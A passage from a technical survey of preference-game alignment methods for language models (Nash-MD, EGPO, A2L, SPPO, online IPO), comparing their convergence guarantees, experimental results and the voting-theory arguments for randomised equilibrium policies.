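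Each update multiplies the bound on the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by $1 - \eta\tau$. The EGPO paper also allows for random errors in the estimated win rates. If their variance is at most about $\sigma^2$, convergence is as fast as before but stops at an expected divergence of up to $4\sigma^2\log(3n)/\tau$. A weaker penalty (smaller $\tau$) brings the target closer to the original equilibrium but makes training more sensitive to these errors.

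With exact win rates and an even reference policy, EGPO can also get within any chosen duality gap $\varepsilon$ of the original equilibrium. The developer sets $\tau = \varepsilon/(4\log n)$ and runs on the order of $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the proof requires a learning rate $\eta$ of at most $1/(\tau + 2n + 1)$. With three responses and $\tau = 0.1$ the limit is 0.14, but with $10^{500}$ responses it is less than $10^{-500}$. For a language model the guarantee would therefore require an impossible number of updates, although larger learning rates may work in practice.

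Chen and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights, a method that gets a similar effect from one set of win rates per update by counting the latest set twice. It needs no KL penalty. They prove that the latest policy converges linearly to the original equilibrium after a burn-in period, even if there are many equilibria.

Like COMAL's, this result requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. The bound on the burn-in period contains the factor $n^2/\varepsilon_{\min}^6$, where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium the method approaches. Since $\varepsilon_{\min}$ can't exceed $1/n$, this factor is at least $n^8$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of methods that includes this one, even in games with two actions per player.

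### Turning the average into the latest policy

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct approach, a reduction called A2L. It runs an ordinary method in the background but always plays the average of the policies that method has produced so far, so the latest policy played converges whenever that average does.

The background method needs win rates against its own latest policy, which no one has played. A2L recovers them by subtraction. If $\bar u^t$ is the list of win rates against the average of the first $t$ policies, and $u^k$ is the list against the $k$-th policy alone, then

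$$u^t = t\,\bar u^t - \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} u^k.$$

For instance, if a response wins 50% of the time against the first policy and 52% against the average of the first two, it must win 54% of the time against the second, because a win rate against a mixture is the average of the win rates against its parts. That rule does not hold with the KL penalty, so the reduction applies to the original game but not the regularised one.

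A2L combined with optimistic multiplicative weights guarantees an exploitability of at most $4\log n/T$ after $T$ updates, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. Reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes at most about 440 updates for three responses and 460,000 for $10^{500}$. If each player sees only the outcomes of the responses it gave, the guarantee weakens to roughly $(n/T)^{1/5}$, which is useless when $n$ is that large.

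A running average is easy to keep for a table of probabilities, but for language models it brings back the storage problem, because the policy being played is a mixture of all the earlier networks. A2L therefore meets the formal definition of last-iterate convergence but does not give developers the single network they wanted. The paper lists the need for a running average as a limitation compared with extragradient methods.

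### Working with weights and samples

The proximal point method of Tiapkin and colleagues is the only one of these with a guarantee for policies that share weights across prompts. They start with simple self-play, in which the model produces two responses to a prompt, the judge picks one, and a gradient step makes the winner more likely. They prove that this converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. They don't know whether convergence actually requires a strong penalty or only their proof does, but in their experiments with weak penalties, exploitability did not always fall steadily.

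To remove the requirement, Tiapkin and colleagues add a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model. Each round approximately solves the game with both penalties, then updates the recent version. Their method converges to the regularised equilibrium because it keeps the original reference policy throughout. COMAL also solves a series of penalised games, but it discards the original reference policy.

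The guarantee also holds with individual judgments instead of exact win rates. For a single prompt with a separate score for each response, reaching a regularised exploitability of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For many prompts and a suitable family of parameterised policies, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are 10,000 and 100 million comparisons, before constant factors. The second figure also depends on the earlier assumptions about the network, which large models probably don't meet.

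Tiapkin and colleagues also trained neural networks on a synthetic game whose preferences no reward function could represent. Exploitability sometimes rose during training under every method they compared with theirs, including Nash-MD and EGPO. Guarantees of steady progress for tabular policies may therefore not hold for neural networks.

### Guarantees and costs compared

All the methods in the table treat the two players symmetrically, unlike the Stackelberg methods, in which one player commits to a policy first.

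| Method | Equilibrium reached | Guarantee for the latest policy | Work per update | Exact win rates assumed? | Table of probabilities assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Divergence at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ | One step against a mixture | Yes | Yes |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | Original | Linear within each game, no overall rate | One step, with occasional changes of reference | Yes | Yes |
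| COMAL | Original, if one uses every response | Converges, no rate | A whole regularised game per change of reference | Yes | Yes |
| EGPO | Regularised, or near the original with a small $\tau$ | Linear for the regularised game | Two steps | Only for the original game | Yes |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original, if one uses every response | Linear after a burn-in period | One step | Yes | Yes |
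| A2L with optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Exploitability at most $4\log n/T$ | One step and a running average | Yes, for this rate | Yes |
| Proximal point | Regularised | Exploitability $\varepsilon$, plus an error from the network's limits | Many gradient steps per round | No | No, but the network must meet other conditions |

The total computation depends on the work in each update as well as the number of updates. Several of these methods define the next policy as the exact solution of a smaller optimisation problem. Developers can take only a few gradient steps on that problem, and the resulting errors can accumulate. The EGPO paper avoids this by rewriting each of its method's two steps as a single gradient step on a squared error. But this assumes that the developer can sample uniformly from all possible responses. For a language model, nearly all of those would be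 gibberish, so the paper's experiments sample from the current model at a temperature of 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely.

Tiapkin and colleagues left both Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model experiments because the available implementations were too slow, at an estimated GPU time of about 1,000 hours per configuration. The bottleneck was sampling from the geometric mixture for Nash-MD, and repeatedly moving the optimiser's data in and out of memory for EGPO. Their own practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the separate rounds with a moving average of the model's past weights, so it needs only one extra copy of the model beyond the reference policy. The convergence proof covers the version with separate rounds.

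## What happens when language models are trained this way?

When AI judges compare outputs, models trained towards an equilibrium usually beat the models they started from, and some beat models trained by RLHF. In small tasks with three options, training can also find the right mixture of answers. But none of the experiments below shows that a language model writing ordinary text reached an equilibrium, and two results suggest that one widely tested method did not.

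### The training loop

Training repeats three steps. The program picks a prompt and generates at least two responses to it, a judge compares them, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response more likely. The methods differ in which policy generates the opposing response and how the judge's choice changes the weights.

Munos and colleagues call their version Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient. It uses the gradient step given earlier, and the opponent is a token-by-token blend of the current model and the reference policy, with weight $\beta$ on the reference policy. A person could replace the preference model and give immediate verdicts, which would avoid that model's errors but would be slow and noisy.

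The convergence proof for Nash-MD does not cover Nash-MD-PG, which takes a single gradient step in each round instead of solving a small optimisation problem exactly. Nash-MD-PG also keeps the reference policy's weight in the blend fixed at $\beta$, whereas in Nash-MD that weight is $\eta\tau$ and shrinks during training.

With a fixed $\beta$, training can settle only on the best reply to the blend. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is very close to the regularised equilibrium, as in the earlier Nash-MD example. At $\beta = 1$ the opponent is always the reference policy, and training in the same example would settle on about 45%, 32% and 23% for A, B and C, compared with 42.7%, 26.7% and 30.6% at the equilibrium. At $\beta = 0$ the model competes only with itself, which is called self-play.

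### Direct losses

Policy gradients can be unstable in large models, so several methods train on a simpler loss, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target. One of them starts from identity preference optimisation (IPO), which learns from a fixed set of compared pairs. For a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, its loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

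People disagree, so $y$ sometimes wins against $y'$ and sometimes loses. The average loss over their verdicts is smallest when the log-ratio for $y$ over $y'$ equals $(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12)/\tau$. Averaging over the opposing responses as well gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\tau}$, where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the pairs. Ordinary IPO therefore finds the best reply to the fixed opponent $\mu$.

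*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changes only the source of the pairs. In its first method, online IPO, the current model writes both responses, so $\mu$ equals $\pi$ and the formula becomes the one for the regularised equilibrium. The paper proves that the average update is identical to that of self-play in the regularised game. Each update uses both responses, which can make it less noisy than a policy gradient that adjusts only one. The second method, IPO-MD, draws the pairs from a blend of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does.

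Generating fresh pairs does not turn every preference method into a Nash method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular way to get the same result as RLHF without a separate reward model. Calandriello and colleagues show that, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF policy remains a resting point of DPO when the current model writes the pairs. Online IPO and online DPO therefore differ in the same way as NLHF and RLHF. In the earlier example where 60% of people prefer A to B, with $\tau = 0.1$, the target for online IPO is to give A 73% of the time, while the target for online DPO is 98%.

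Two other methods have almost the same name. Swamy and colleagues call theirs self-play preference optimisation (SPO). This is the method described earlier, in which a response's reward is its win rate against the model's other responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently developed a version for large language models, which they abbreviate to SPPO. Both approximate mirror descent in the original game. Mirror descent multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$ and divides by a factor $Z$ to make the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z$ exactly for a language model, so Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z$ with $\eta/2$ and minimise

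$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

Training should make a response more likely if it wins more than half the time against the current model, and less likely if it wins less often than that. A loss on pairs, such as DPO's, controls only the gap between the winner and the loser, so the gap can widen while the winner's probability stays the same or falls. SPPO avoids this by setting a separate target for each response.

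The theory behind SPPO only loosely describes what happens in practice. Replacing $\log Z$ with $\eta/2$ is accurate when $\eta$ is small, because a policy wins half the time against itself. The convergence proof requires $\eta$ to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ rounds, and it applies to the average of all the policies. Wu and colleagues' experiments use $\eta = 1{,}000$, run for three rounds and keep the latest policy. At that setting, the target for a response that wins 60% of the time is $e^{100}$ times its previous probability, which a short training run can't approach. The loss mostly determines which responses the network favours and how strongly, much as a policy gradient would, and Wu and colleagues describe the method as a variant of policy gradient.

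| Method | Who writes the opposing response | How the weights change | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | Blend of the current and reference policies | Policy gradient | Nash-MD, for the regularised equilibrium |
| Online IPO | Current policy | Squared loss on each pair | Self-play in the regularised game |
| IPO-MD | Blend, which writes both responses | Squared loss on each pair | The same game, with Nash-MD's sampling |
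| SPO | Current policy | Reinforcement learning, with the win rate as reward | Mirror descent in the original game |
| SPPO | Policy from the previous round | Squared loss on each response | Mirror descent in the original game |

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained a preference model and a Bradley-Terry reward model, each with 3 billion weights, on 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model matched the human choice up to about 78% of the time, and the reward model up to about 76%.

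They then took a smaller model, already fine-tuned on example summaries, and trained copies of it for 10,000 steps each. One copy learned by RLHF from the reward model, and the others learned from the preference model with different values of $\beta$. The starting model was the reference policy in every run.

For the main evaluation, a much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, chose between summaries from each pair of trained models. It made 2,000 choices per pair, so the sampling error is at most about 2.3 percentage points either way. Munos and colleagues also scored the models with the preference model used in training, including the KL penalties in the payoff.

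| Opponent in training | Preferred to the starting model (PaLM 2) | Preferred to RLHF (PaLM 2) | Payoff against RLHF (training judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself ($\beta = 0$) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| Blend, $\beta = 0.125$ | 98.2% | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| Blend, $\beta = 0.25$ | 98.9% | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| Blend, $\beta = 0.375$ | 98.7% | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| Blend, $\beta = 0.5$ | 98.5% | 50.1% | 66.1% |
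| Blend, $\beta = 0.625$ | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| Blend, $\beta = 0.75$ | 96.5% | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Starting model ($\beta = 1$) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.7% |

PaLM 2 preferred the model trained with $\beta = 0.125$ to every other model in the comparison, including RLHF, self-play and several models trained against running averages of their own past weights. The closest result was against the model with $\beta = 0.375$, over which it was preferred 53% of the time.

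Munos and colleagues warn that their experiment was not a fair comparison of NLHF and RLHF. The two methods learned from different judges, whose quality affects the results. The experiment was also small, and they did not tune each method carefully. They say they wanted to show how to implement NLHF, not to prove it superior. They also note that Calandriello and colleagues, who tuned each algorithm separately, got somewhat different results.

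As $\beta$ increases, the win rate against RLHF falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%. Sampling error in the evaluation is too small to explain these changes easily, so they may come partly from chance in the training runs. If so, a single run per setting can't identify the best value of $\beta$.

The choice of judge matters even more. Self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF when judged by the preference model used to train it, but only 48.9% when judged by PaLM 2. The penalties in the training judge's figures account for an unknown part of this gap. The rest suggests that the Nash methods learned some habits that their training judge rated more highly than PaLM 2 did. RLHF was trained with a different judge, so it had no chance to learn them.

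The model trained against the fixed starting model did worse than the other trained models even at the task it was trained for. It scored 93.3% against that opponent with the training judge, compared with 98.1% for self-play and 97.5% for RLHF. These scores include the penalty, so they measure exactly what this model was meant to maximise. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted by exploiting the preference model's reaction to that one opponent, but overfitting should have given it a high score here. Since other models scored higher without training for this task, 10,000 training steps were not enough to find the best reply even to an opponent that never changed. An equilibrium is harder to reach because the opponent improves as well.

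### Three rounds of SPPO

Wu and colleagues used more varied prompts and started from larger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are open chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion weights, compared the responses in pairs. The researchers kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, estimated how often each would beat the current model, and trained the model on them with the squared loss.

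The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with its own. Because GPT-4-Turbo tends to favour longer text, the benchmark also includes a win rate that corrects for length.

| Model | Win rate, corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| After three rounds of DPO | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
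| After three rounds of IPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| After three rounds of SPPO | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 22.9% | 22.6% | 1,899 |
| After three rounds of SPPO | 38.8% | 39.9% | 2,066 |

DPO and IPO did better in earlier rounds, with corrected win rates of up to 24.2% and 23.8%. The company Snorkel had trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO and the same judge. That model reached 26.4%, so part of SPPO's lead over Wu and colleagues' own DPO runs may reflect how well they tuned DPO.

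Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, the Mistral model's score rose from 12.6 to 23.3, compared with 20.7 for Snorkel's model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer separately, its score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after one round and finished at 7.59. Its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two rounds, then slipped to 66.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences may not improve these abilities and can harm them.

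These results show that SPPO can improve a model as rated by a much stronger judge than the one used in training. They are weaker evidence that the game-theoretic approach caused the improvement. Iterative IPO also trains the model towards a best reply to its current responses, so the experiment compares two methods with similar goals. Wu and colleagues did not compare SPPO with a model trained by ordinary RLHF on a reward model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of using pairwise preferences. Most of the gain could come from repeatedly generating new responses and learning from the better ones.

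### Three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* has the most direct test of whether a language model can learn to randomise. The test used Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights that had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and ended just before the answer, so the model only had to add "red", "blue" or "green". For each task, the researchers invented a population of voters and sampled 2,048 comparisons from it. They trained one copy of the model by RLHF and another by SPO.

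In the first task, two voters ranked the colours red, green, blue and three ranked them blue, red, green. As in the earlier example with five annotators, the Condorcet winner (blue) differed from the response with the highest Borda score (red). RLHF almost always answered red, while SPO almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the list, RLHF switched to blue, even though no voter had changed their mind about red and blue. SPO still answered blue.

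The third task used the symmetric three-voter cycle described earlier. SPO gave each colour about a third of the time. RLHF, trained without a KL penalty, settled on green.

All of this agrees with the theory, but the task is very artificial:

- The model saw one fixed prompt and had three possible answers, each a single word.
- SPO looked up the voters' preferences in the dataset, so it had no preference model that could make mistakes.
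- The researchers made 10% of every SPO training batch an even sample of the three colours, so the model could not stop trying any of them.
- They gave SPO a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability over more answers, but did not give RLHF one.

The entropy bonus makes the third result harder to interpret. It acts like a KL penalty towards an even reference policy, and an even split is also the equilibrium of a symmetric cycle. A model could therefore reach one third for each colour because of the game, the bonus or both. The bonus can't have been very strong, since the same method gave blue almost all the probability in the first task. But it may have kept the policy from circling in the third task, as a KL penalty does. An uneven cycle would be a better test, because its equilibrium differs from the equal shares that the bonus favours. With the population of 40%, 30% and 30%,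 the equilibrium is 40%, 20% and 40%.

Swamy and colleagues ran a test of this kind outside language models. They combined three groups with opposed rankings of three options and varied the sizes of the groups. The policy learned by SPO closely matched the exact equilibrium across the different populations. The comparison method refitted its reward model throughout training, but its policy still typically ended up choosing one option.

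In contrast, their other experiment used a simulated four-legged robot, and the judge compared where it finished on a flat surface. A finishing point lost to any point in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the point further from the centre won. No direction was best, so the equilibrium spreads the robot's finishing points evenly around the centre. During training the robot visited every direction, sweeping out full circles. But this even spread describes the whole run, so a developer who kept only the last version might get a robot that favours whichever direction training had reached.

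Swamy and colleagues also tested SPO on tasks with a true reward, where it usually learned at least as quickly as the method with a reward model. When they reversed some of the judge's verdicts at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks. This is probably because a reward model averages out mistakes, and their version of SPO had no model to do this. Language-model training normally uses a learned judge, which can average out mistakes.

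### What a win rate can establish

A high win rate against a baseline shows that a model improved on that baseline, but not that it is close to an equilibrium. A policy further from equilibrium can even have the higher win rate.

Suppose researchers test policies for the population of 40%, 30% and 30% against a baseline that always gives B. "Always A" wins 70% of the time, so it looks much better than the equilibrium policy, which wins exactly 50% of the time, as it does against every other mixture of A, B and C. But "always C" would beat "always A" 60% of the time. An equilibrium policy wins easily only against policies that give bad answers. The 98% win rates in the summarisation experiment are therefore mainly evidence that training removed bad summaries, and they don't measure whether the model mixes good ones correctly.

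In the summarisation experiment, the model with $\beta = 0.125$ beat all 13 others, so always using that model is a deterministic equilibrium of a contest restricted to those 14. But nobody trained any of the other 13 specifically to beat it, and the comparison averages over prompts, so the model could lose badly on some of them. PaLM 2's preferences contain a cycle among lower-ranked models: RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat one of the models with averaged weights, and that model beat RLHF. All three majorities were between 51.0% and 51.2%, well within the sampling error.

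There is some evidence that SPPO's training stopped short of the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues compared the finished models using PairRM, the judge that defines the training game, and after the third round it preferred IPO's responses to SPPO's. A policy at the unregularised equilibrium would not lose to any rival more than half the time, so SPPO had not reached it. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to PairRM's preference for long answers, which favoured IPO, and they point to SPPO's better results with GPT-4 as judge. They may well be right that SPPO produced the better model. But the equilibrium they set out to find is defined by PairRM's preferences, including its bias towards length, so a model closer to it might be worse for users.

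A second result also suggests that the trained models are some way from the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues tested a version of each model that writes 16 responses and returns the one PairRM ranks highest. At an unregularised equilibrium, every response the model uses wins exactly half the time against the model itself, so PairRM's preferences would give no basis for picking one over another. Yet returning the top-ranked response raised the corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 28.5% to 32.1% after the third round. The gain was 5.3 percentage points before training and 3.9, 4.3 and 3.6 points after the three rounds, so it shrank only a little. GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses in this test, so the gains are only indirect evidence about PairRM's game. Wu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the model had not over-optimised for PairRM, which is compatible with the model being some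 way from the equilibrium.

Other developers could use the same procedure as a test that takes little compute. They would draw several responses to a prompt, have the training judge choose the best, and measure how often the judge prefers it to a fresh response from the model. A win rate well above one half would show that the model is exploitable in the unregularised game. A rate near one half would be weaker evidence that it is not, because a rival might win with a response that the model almost never writes. With a KL penalty, some responses win more than half the time even at the equilibrium, so developers would have to include the penalty in the score.

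The experiments that directly measure exploitability use games small enough to solve, such as the synthetic games of Tiapkin and colleagues described earlier. Swamy and colleagues' three-option task also has a known equilibrium for comparison. For ordinary text, both Munos and colleagues and Wu and colleagues rely on win rates and benchmark scores.

Neither of those studies reports how much the trained model's answers to a single prompt vary. A simple measure would be the agreement rate, the probability that two independent draws for the same prompt give the same response. A policy that gives three answers 40%, 20% and 40% of the time has an agreement rate of 36%. In the cyclic colour task, the rate is about 33% for the SPO model and nearly 100% for the RLHF model. For longer text, researchers would need to group responses that give the same answer in different words. They would also need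 to compare prompts with and without a Condorcet winner, since sampling and the KL penalty produce variation on both kinds of prompt.

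## What are the arguments for a randomised policy?

Supporters of the equilibrium policy make four main arguments: no alternative beats it on average, it satisfies voting principles that no deterministic rule can satisfy together, it changes smoothly with the population, and it comes with a guarantee about people's average satisfaction. The first three concern randomising itself, while the fourth is mainly a reason to prefer pairwise comparisons to rewards. Some researchers add that randomising respects minority views, but the equilibrium doesn't give minorities a proportionate share of the answers.

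### No alternative wins on average

In the population split 40%, 30% and 30%, a majority would replace any fixed response with another one. Halpern and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy has to break the cycle somewhere. The equilibrium mixture of 40% A, 20% B and 40% C avoids this problem, since no alternative beats it more than half the time.

This guarantee applies to the lottery but not to the response it produces. Once the policy has drawn A, 60% of people would still prefer C.

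The guarantee also holds only on average over people, which differs from winning a majority vote between policies. Suppose the developer asks everyone whether to keep the equilibrium policy or switch to "always C", and each person votes for the policy that more often gives them the better response.

| Group | Equilibrium gives a better response than C | Same response | C is better | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
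| 40%: A, B, C | 60% | 40% | 0% | Keep |
| 30%: B, C, A | 20% | 40% | 40% | Switch |
| 30%: C, A, B | 0% | 40% | 60% | Switch |

"Always C" wins this vote against the equilibrium by 60% to 40%. Its average win rate is still one half, because the 40% who want to keep the equilibrium have more to lose than the others have to gain. "Always C" would then lose a vote to "always B" by 70% to 30%, so switching to it would not end the disagreement. But the equilibrium is unbeaten only when policies are compared by average win rate, the measure that defines the game.

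The gain from randomising depends on the size of the majorities. Here, randomising raises the worst-case win rate from 40%, for "always A", to 50%. If all three majorities in the cycle were 51%, the gain would be one percentage point.

### Axioms from voting theory

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* draws on two papers in voting theory. In the first, from 2016, Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig study two axioms, which are conditions that a voting rule should meet for every possible set of voters.

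Population consistency requires that if two separate groups lead to the same lottery, the combined group leads to it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the majority margins in the combined group are a weighted average of the margins in the two groups. So if a lottery's average margin against every rival is at least zero in both groups, it is also at least zero in the combined group.

Composition consistency requires that if everyone ranks several wordings of an answer next to each other, the rule first chooses between answers as if that answer had one wording, and then chooses a wording. The number of wordings then doesn't affect the answer's total probability.

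No deterministic rule for choosing winners satisfies both axioms. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that maximal lotteries are the only lottery rule that satisfies both, given mild conditions such as continuity.

A similar conflict, between population consistency and choosing the Condorcet winner, is easier to demonstrate. Suppose 100 people rank three responses A, B, C, another 100 rank them B, C, A, and another 100 rank them C, A, B. Their preferences form a symmetric cycle, but a deterministic rule has to pick one response, say A. In a second group of 200 people, 110 rank the responses A, C, B and 90 rank them C, A, B, so A is the Condorcet winner and the rule picks it again. When the two groups merge, C beats A by 290 to 210 and B by 300 to 200, so the rule has to pick C.

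A rule that picked B or C for the first group would fail in the same way if the second group's options were relabelled to match. The maximal lottery avoids this problem because it gives the first group an even mixture and the second group A, so the two groups do not have the same outcome to begin with.

In the second paper, from 2020, Brandl and Brandt revisit Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that if a method combines people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives, then a single person decides everything. Brandl and Brandt allow lotteries as outcomes and no longer require the collective preference to be transitive. Exactly one method then meets Arrow's other conditions and treats everyone equally, and the outcomes it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

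This result assumes that a person's ranking of the responses settles all their preferences between lotteries, and that they prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better response. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C would then be indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. That seems wrong if A is only slightly better than B and C is dangerous. B and the coin flip also tie in the preference game, because this person prefers B to the outcome of the flip exactly half the time.

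*Jackpot!* also says that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". For ordinary rules, it formally defines this independence to mean that the choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. Maximal lotteries don't meet that standard. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, they give A and C equally often, but they always give C if B is unavailable. They do meet a weaker standard, because removing a response that the lottery never gives leaves the lottery in equilibrium. This is why removing green in the colour experiment did not affect the equilibrium answer.

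The axioms apply to the exact lottery for one prompt without a KL penalty. With a penalty, extra wordings of an answer can matter again. If they make the reference policy more likely to give that answer, they also make the regularised equilibrium more likely to give it.

### Small changes in the population

Munos and colleagues base the smoothness argument mentioned earlier on an example with three responses and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference within one pair of responses and is indifferent within the other two.

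| Type | Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/3 - \epsilon$ | $y_2$ over $y_1$ |
| 2 | $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ | $y_1$ over $y_3$ |
| 3 | $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ | $y_3$ over $y_2$ |

People who are indifferent between two outputs split evenly, so the margin in each pair equals the share of the one type of person who has a preference. By the earlier rule for three-way cycles, the equilibrium gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ each, and $y_3$ a probability of $1/3 - \epsilon$.

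RLHF ranks the responses by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is $1/2 + 3\epsilon/8$ for $y_1$, $1/2 - 3\epsilon/8$ for $y_2$ and $1/2$ for $y_3$. Without a KL penalty, the RLHF policy always gives $y_1$ when $\epsilon$ is positive and $y_2$ when it is negative. If $\epsilon$ changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the RLHF policy switches from always giving $y_1$ to always giving $y_2$, while no equilibrium probability changes by more than two percentage points.

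The contrast mostly disappears once RLHF has a penalty. The fitted rewards for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are about $\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ and 0. With a uniform reference policy, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, RLHF gives the three responses about 37%, 30% and 33% of the time. Changing $\epsilon$ to −0.01 only swaps the first two percentages.

The equilibrium can also change abruptly when preferences are nearly tied. Smoothness is therefore a good argument for randomising when preferences form a stable cycle, but a KL penalty makes the policy change smoothly under either method.

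### Average satisfaction

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction a method can lose because it sees only comparisons. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A person with utilities $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big).$$

Here $\beta$, which is unrelated to the blend weight in Nash-MD-PG, sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At $\beta = 5$, someone whose utilities for two responses are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, compared with 62% if the utilities differ by 0.1. Although each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, the population as a whole does not necessarily follow one.

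The distortion of a method is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility its policy achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that the policy might deliver only half of what was possible. Without a KL constraint, NLHF has a distortion of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is $(\tfrac12 + o(1))\beta$, or about half of $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this expression and a lower bound that approaches $\beta$ as $\beta$ grows.

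| $\beta$ | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The gap between NLHF and RLHF widens when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. NLHF keeps the same bound on distortion, measured against the best policy within that limit. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and can be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

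The proof for NLHF is short. Write $\bar u(\pi)$ for the average utility of a policy. Gölz and colleagues show that a win rate can exceed one half only by a limited amount:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,\bar u(\pi) - \ell\,\bar u(\pi')\big), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac12}{\beta}.$$

$L$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Let $\pi$ be the equilibrium policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is at least zero, because no policy beats the equilibrium. So $\bar u(\pi')$ is at most $L/\ell$ times $\bar u(\pi)$, and $L/\ell$ is the distortion above.

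With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee less distortion when there are many responses. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for every other. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. Every pairwise vote is then almost exactly tied, so comparisons can't identify the special response, even though its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other. The absolute loss is small, though, because the average utilities are only about 0.025 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

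RLHF's exponential distortion has a different cause. A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with $\beta = 5$ has three responses, X, Y and Z.

| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that 99% of the responses in the comparison pool are Z. The rewards for X and Y then depend mainly on how they do against Z. Y wins 3.6% of the time and X wins 3.2%, so Y gets the higher reward. Suppose also that the reference policy splits evenly between X and Y and almost never gives Z, and that the KL limit prevents the trained policy from shifting to Z. RLHF then gives Y nearly every time, and the average utility is 0.03, compared with 0.194 for X.

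NLHF chooses X here because 71% of people prefer it to Y. Its advantage comes from comparing X and Y directly instead of through a reward that depends on the comparison pool. Randomising doesn't contribute, because NLHF's answer is also practically deterministic. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the comparison pool matches the reference policy.

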